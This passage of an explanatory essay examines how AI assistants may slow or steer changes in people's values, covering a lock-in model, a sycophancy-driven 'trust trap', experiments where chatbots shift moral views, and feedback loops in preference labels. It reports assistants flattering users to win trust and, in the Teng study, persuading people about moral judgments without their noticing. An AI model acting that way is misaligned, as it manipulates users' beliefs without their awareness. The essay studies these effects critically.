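The same equations give the last column of the table when the environment jumps once and then stays constant. Right after the jump, M still matches the old environment and slows the user's adaptation to the new one. Tomašev and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where recovery took longer as α rose and much longer when λ was also low.

In one run, Tomašev and colleagues moved the environment by an extreme amount at step 30 and ended the run at step 150. Users with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with an α of 0.5 appeared trapped in their old values, but the run may have been too short to show them recovering. With the other settings at their defaults, the equations show that these users still have more than a third of the gap left when the run ends, and that they close 90% of it after about 290 steps. Tomašev and colleagues also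 prove that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away in the basic model, so the shock causes a long delay rather than permanent lock-in.

A fixed written standard has a more lasting effect. In an extension of the model, the assistant's estimate also moves toward a developer's constitution, C, which never changes. If C pulls on the estimate as strongly as the user's values do, then with the default settings the user's values follow the environment at only half its speed, and the gap never stops growing. Real developers do revise their constitutions, so this result is mainly a reason to keep revising them.

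### The trust trap

In the model, the probability that people use the assistant is e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between V and M, and γ (5 by default) sets how much a mismatch puts them off. Use therefore depends on how closely the assistant agrees with the user, so people may keep using an outdated assistant if their own standards are outdated in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

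Suppose λ is 0.02 and the environment drifts by the default 0.002 units per step, always in the same direction. The assistant is then 0.34 units behind the environment but only 0.1 units behind the user, who relies on it 95% of the time. If the user judged the assistant by its distance from the environment instead, they would rely on it 56% of the time.

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, hides even the mismatch that users could otherwise notice. The model represents sycophancy by multiplying γ by 1 − s, where s ranges from 0 to almost 1. When a user and an assistant are 0.5 units apart, the probability that the user uses the assistant is 29% without sycophancy and 88% when s is 0.9.

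There is good evidence that people trust assistants that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their lives with an AI model. Compared with people who talked to a non-sycophantic version, those who talked to a sycophantic one were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

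However, the equations leave out part of the trap. Tomašev and colleagues describe a loop in which trust leads to more use and more use to more influence, but they hold the influence constant. The probability of use determines how often the assistant acts for the user but does not affect α, so a simulated user who gave up the assistant would still be influenced by it just as strongly.

### When the standard itself slows down

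So far the environment has moved independently of what people value. But institutions also respond to public opinion. In another extension, E moves toward the population's average values at a rate κ, while outside forces such as new technology push it forward. The resulting speed, as a fraction of the speed those forces alone would produce, is

1 / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

If κ equals w, the environment moves at half of full speed without assistants, a third with the default assistant, and a seventh if λ is 0.02. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because people and their institutions slow each other down.

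This slowing would be hard to detect. In the slowest case, the user lags the environment by 120 steps, but each step is only a seventh of its original length, so the gap equals about 17 original steps. This is less than the 20-step gap for a user without an assistant in the basic model. A developer who measured only the gap between people and their environment would see nothing unusual, although change had slowed by 86%. Anchor comparisons would also show a nearly stable standard, but not that it would have moved further without assistants.

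### What the model assumes

In the model, it is a theorem that any constant influence from the assistant, however weak, increases the total error. This follows almost directly from the fact that the modelled assistant has no information about the environment beyond what it learned from the user, so it can never help the user learn faster. A real assistant, however, might tell someone about a new medical guideline before their doctor does.

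The doubling of the lag also depends on the environment changing in a steady direction. In the baseline simulations, it moves at random. For random steps of the same size, the equations give a typical distance between user and environment of about 3.2 steps without an assistant and 4.3 with one, an increase of only a third. The doubling therefore fits long trends, such as the move toward secular values in most countries, better than changes in fashion.

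An assistant that slowed its users' adaptation while their society abandoned human rights would also score badly, because E defines which values fit. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish harmful drift from useful adaptation.

Finally, the model's parameters are assumed rather than estimated from data. Everyone in the model has an assistant with the same settings, and no generation replaces another. The formulas show which quantities matter, above all the ratio of α to λ, but they don't estimate how much today's assistants slow changes in people's standards.

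### Experiments on moral views

Experiments can at least test whether α is greater than zero. In an early one, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set to favor one side. The assistant changed both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterward.

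In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects extend to moral views and whether they last. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one of two sets of instructions. One version reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against harming people, and the other from an action's overall consequences. Participants judged 20 dilemmas. In ten, a harmful act would produce a greater benefit, so the two approaches conflicted. In the other ten, the benefit was too small to justify the harm under either approach. The researchers compared the answers to score each person's rule-based and consequence-based thinking separately.

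In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone once more. Each chatbot raised the score for its own approach and left the score for the other approach unchanged. The table shows the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

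| Score | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based thinking | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Consequence-based thinking | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The second study had 274 American participants, including a control group that never talked to a chatbot. Participants also said whether they would vote for 11 new policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and restrictions on guns. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening rule-based thinking, made people less likely to vote for each of the 11. The other chatbot had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that people who think in terms of rules see supporting a new policy as riskier than leaving things alone. If so, an assistant could slow social change even if it had no record of its users' past values. But the estimate assumes that the change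 in moral scores caused the change in policy answers, which the experiment didn't test separately.

The follow-up used the same dilemmas people had discussed, so some participants may have remembered particular arguments. Two weeks is also short compared with the years over which standards change. And the researchers had instructed both chatbots to reason from one moral theory, which ordinary assistants don't consistently do.

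Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report similar persistence in a smaller experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts they had rated above five and for strictness on acts they had rated below five. Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the high ratings had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. Among the 26 who also had low ratings, these had risen from 3.2 to 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that avoided moral topics, which suggests they hadn't noticed its purpose.

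The design makes the size of the effect uncertain. People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this, because ratings of those acts began near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues say further analysis ruled out this explanation.

These experiments show that α can be greater than zero, but they contradict the model's assumption about direction, because people moved toward whatever position the researchers had instructed the chatbots to argue. An assistant could speed up a change in its users' views if it followed a newer standard than they did, or slow the change if its training was outdated.

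### Loops between people and models

An assistant can hold a standard in place only if its influence also returns to it through new training data. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias from people to an AI system and back to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their judgments chose it 65% of the time. New participants then gave their own answer for each group before seeing the classifier's. These answers went from 50% "more sad" at the start to 61% in the last block.

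The classifier exaggerated the bias because the judgments were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3% bias, it reproduced the 3%, but when they trained it on random labels with the same bias, its output was "more sad" every time. Preference data are noisy too, and preference training can exaggerate a majority view in a similar way.

People who learned from other people's judgments did not amplify the bias, and accurate AI systems improved people's judgments. Unlike preference studies, the experiment had a correct answer for the faces against which to measure the bias.

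Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model mathematically how such a loop could become permanent. In their model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from an assistant that combines everyone's beliefs. Suppose a user tells the assistant that cooked rice keeps for three days. The assistant includes this in its answer to her, and she takes the answer as independent confirmation. She has counted her own opinion twice, and the assistant then learns from her increased confidence.

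This runs out of control when the number of users, multiplied by the assistant's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the assistant, is above 1. The group then becomes permanently certain of a false answer. With 100 users, this happens when both levels of trust are just over 0.1. Shocks die away in the DeepMind model because people always learn from the environment at the same rate, whereas in this model their confidence grows so fast that new observations stop affecting what they believe.

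However, this result is about facts. There is no correct number of warnings for an answer to contain, so for tastes the model suggests only that people become too sure of a shared view. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 conversations that people had with OpenAI's GPT models over about a year. At all three version changes they could test, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell faster or rose more slowly after the new version replaced the old one. The longer trends were inconsistent, with variety falling among GPT-4 users and rising among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically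 significant. They call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The variety of ideas in messages can also change because people ask about different things, even if their values stay the same.

### Clinical models that spoil their own data

Hospitals face a simpler version of this loop. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain blood result would die without extra treatment. A model learns this and alerts doctors, whose treatment saves 20 of those 40. The hospital's records now show 20 deaths per 100. A model retrained on those records will predict a lower risk for patients with that blood result, although the risk without treatment has not changed.

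Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports the results for three situations. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model does not flag.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
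| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model for kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the second situation, the death model performs worse even though no earlier version of it was ever in use. Doctors who prevent kidney injury also prevent some deaths, which changes the records the new model learns from. Similarly, a competitor's assistant could influence a company's preference data. These losses are simulated, and in a real hospital they would depend on how often doctors acted on the alerts and how well the treatment worked.

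Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track which patients' care a model has influenced. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that data from those patients may be unsuitable for training other models. A hospital can at least look up which patients triggered an alert, but an AI developer seldom knows which assistants its labelers use or what they have discussed with them.

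### Fresh labels from people who use assistants

Most remedies for an outdated assistant depend on new human judgments, which developers usually treat as independent of the assistant. That assumption is becoming harder to defend, because almost everyone in the PRISM resurvey had used a language model by 2025. Judgments made before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are free of its influence, but they are the most likely to be out of date.

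Assistants' influence matters most when opinion is closely divided. In the invented example below, 80% of labelers use assistants that give the cautious answer about rice, which makes those labelers 15 percentage points more likely to prefer that answer.

| Stage of the change | Share who would prefer the cautious answer without AI influence | Share among assistant users | Share in the collected labels |
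|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 45% | 60% | 57% |
| Late | 20% | 35% | 32% |

Early in the change, without the assistants' influence, a majority would have preferred the short answer, but the labels still favor the cautious one. A developer that trained on them would release another cautious assistant. Once opinion has moved further, the labels favor the short answer despite the influence. In this example the assistants delay the change but don't stop it. A stronger influence, or one that grew with each new model, could delay it much longer.

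A language model's suggestions can also influence labelers while they work. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw labels suggested by a language model often adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They felt more confident than people who worked alone and were no more likely to fail simple checks of understanding, so a developer couldn't have found the problem by screening out careless labelers. Language models also scored better when the researchers graded them against the influenced labels. An assistant's agreement with its newest labels is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is up to date.

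Some answers may not come from a person. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of language model use, such as pasted text, in the written answers of 250 survey participants. They suspected it in fewer than 10% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific and in more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm individual cases. When they asked a group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected use. Labelers who only click on the better answer have less reason to consult a model, but those who also explain their choice may well do so, which weakens the advice to ask people for their reasons.

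Developers can reduce these problems by having labelers judge before they see any model's verdict, and by recording which assistants each labeler uses. To measure an assistant's influence, a developer could randomly assign consenting labelers to a cautious or a concise assistant for several weeks, then have both groups judge the same anchor comparisons. Random assignment is needed because people who like cautious answers may choose cautious assistants, which would bias a comparison of heavy and light users. If each person judged one pair, detecting a difference between 50% and 58% would take about 600 people per group. Repeated rounds could also show whether the influence builds up with longer use or fades after people stop using the assistant.
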